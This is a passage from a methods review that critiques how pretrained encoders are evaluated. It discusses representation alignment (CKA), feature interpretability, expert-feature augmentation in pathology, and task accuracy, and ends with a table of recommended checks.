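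The benchmark also measures how much embeddings separate by dataset. In ECG-JEPA's embeddings, nearest neighbours almost always came from the same dataset, which suggests that a classifier trained on recordings from one source might fail on another. The reported F1 scores do not test this because they come from cross-validation, with no separate result for classifiers trained on one dataset and tested on another.

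#### Features that people can interpret

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested a different property of representations: whether people can understand their features. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision models. Participants saw images that activate a feature, then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image or described it in words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

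People understood the features of a conventional supervised model better than those of four newer pretrained models of the same size. Across six models, the correlations between click scores and accuracy were −0.48 for classifying images, −0.54 for labelling regions and 0.12 for grouping parts of an object. None of these correlations was statistically significant. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability and task performance are largely independent.

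Six models are too few to support that conclusion. With six, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. A rough 95% interval for the correlation of −0.48 is −0.93 to 0.54, so the data are compatible with anything from a strong trade-off to a moderate positive relationship. The study does show that high accuracy does not guarantee features people can understand.

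#### Adding expert features to embeddings

Researchers can also test whether expert features improve predictions when added to an embedding. If they do, the embedding lacks some useful information or holds it in a form that the classifier cannot easily use. In *Interpretable Tissue Architecture Complements Pathology Foundation Models*, Shahid and AlGhamdi (2026) added 139 expert features to embeddings from two pathology models to predict two hormone receptors in 1,058 breast cancer patients. The features describe cell types, the shapes of cell nuclei and the arrangement of neighbouring cells.

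Shahid and AlGhamdi divided the measurements into nine groups and tried all 511 combinations of groups. The best combination beat the embedding alone in all 16 comparisons, by 0.13 to 3.25 percentage points of AUC. They selected and scored the best combination on the same patients, which they acknowledge favours the combinations.

If the added features were useless and chance variation in each average AUC had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 511 independent attempts would gain about 1.5 points. Seven of the 16 gains are smaller than that. The real combinations overlap, which reduces this selection bias, but choosing them within the training data would remove it.

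Their second experiment used lung images from only 45 patients. Adding the expert features to the embedding raised the AUC for distinguishing two cancers from 0.714 to 0.797. For distinguishing one of them, adenocarcinoma, from normal tissue, the embedding alone scored 0.856, the combination 0.923, and the expert features alone 0.981. The expert features alone beat the combination on three of the four lung tasks. A hospital with so few patients might therefore do better without the embedding, which a comparison of only the embedding and the combination would not show.

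### When a test becomes a design goal

A representation score becomes harder to interpret once developers design a model around it. In the revised *netFound*, Beltiukov and colleagues base their design principles partly on the failures they reported in the 2025 study. All five researchers who wrote that study also worked on the new model. They acknowledge that this could bias their choice of principles and say they used several kinds of evaluation to limit the risk.

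One principle is to give the model timing, direction and burst sizes directly, so part of its alignment with CICFlowMeter's statistics comes from its inputs. The paper notes that a model given only hand-crafted features would match them closely "by definition" but could miss other useful information.

Developers can raise the score without improving the encoder at all. Take an embedding with 768 independent coordinates of variance 1, none related to flow duration, and append the duration, standardized and multiplied by c. Its CKA with duration becomes

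CKA = c² / √(768 + c⁴).

With c = 10, CKA is 0.96. The encoder has learned nothing, and every other feature now accounts for a smaller share of the embedding's variance.

There is little sign that the netFound team inflated its score in this way. On the four datasets common to both studies, the version tested in 2025 had an average CKA of 0.111, higher than any of the three new versions. The frozen task scores are separate evidence that the new design is useful, since netFound-large scores 0.456 on Crossmarket and the best rival scores 0.232. Timing is legitimate information, and it helps an operator whether the model computes it or is given it.

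It remains unclear how much pretraining contributed. Beltiukov and colleagues did not train versions without individual components, because repeating the pretraining would have taken too much compute. They could train such versions of the small model, which has 53 million parameters instead of 663 million. A check that needs less compute would be to score the timing and burst inputs themselves against the expert features, and report netFound's alignment separately for features that those inputs do not largely determine.

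### The case for task accuracy

Supporters of task-based evaluation can accept many of these criticisms and still prefer it. An operator needs to identify applications correctly, and a hospital needs correct diagnoses. Whether the embedding also resembles established measurements matters less to them. AlphaZero's chess kept improving while some human concepts became harder to predict from its activations, which supports their view.

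Task accuracy also doesn't require a list of expert features, because it is scored against labels that don't restrict how the model reaches its predictions. If a model learns a useful pattern that no expert has named, its accuracy can rise, while its alignment with the expert features may stay the same or fall.

Accuracy can also be compared directly across very different systems. A score of 0.90 on the same test set means the same for a 192-dimensional embedding as for a 1,024-dimensional one, which is not true of CKA or raw cosine similarity. Accuracy can also be measured for models with no embedding. Beltiukov and colleagues note that one earlier benchmark scored both classic and pretrained traffic models on 20 tasks from seven public datasets.

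On this view, shortcuts are a reason to build better test sets. After Beltiukov and colleagues removed the timestamps from Crossmarket, ordinary accuracy was enough to show that ET-BERT had depended on them. Representation tests also get much of their credibility from task scores. Vafa and colleagues, for instance, support their test partly by showing that models that do better on it also do better when fine-tuned on related tasks.

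The case for judging encoders by downstream accuracy is convincing when the task is known, labels are plentiful and the test data resemble the data in deployment. On the corrected Crossmarket results, an operator who can fine-tune should choose Pcap-Encoder (0.870) over netFound-large (0.654), even though netFound has the higher alignment. The case is weaker for an encoder that must serve tasks that have no labels yet, and a developer cannot learn from accuracy alone which information a failing model lacks.

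| Decision | Main evidence | Check to add |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a model to fine-tune for a known task | Fine-tuned accuracy on new sites or recording sessions, with a score for each class | The same architecture trained from random weights |
| Choose one frozen encoder for several tasks | Frozen accuracy on several tasks, with the same type of classifier for every encoder | Training each classifier until its score stops improving |
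| Screen encoders before labels exist | Probes for the features that the future tasks are likely to need | Probes on the raw input and on an untrained copy |
| Decide whether a benchmark score will hold elsewhere | Accuracy on data from another source | Accuracy after removing suspected shortcuts |
| Find out which input fields affect a model | Realistic edits to single properties | Random edits of equal size |
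| Decide whether a model's answers depend on a known feature | Erasure of that feature | Removal of random directions with equal variance |
| Decide whether to add expert features to an embedding | Gain in accuracy on patients or sites not used to choose the features | Accuracy of the expert features alone |
| Decide which part of a pretraining design helped | Versions trained with and without that part | Alignment with features that the model does not receive as input |
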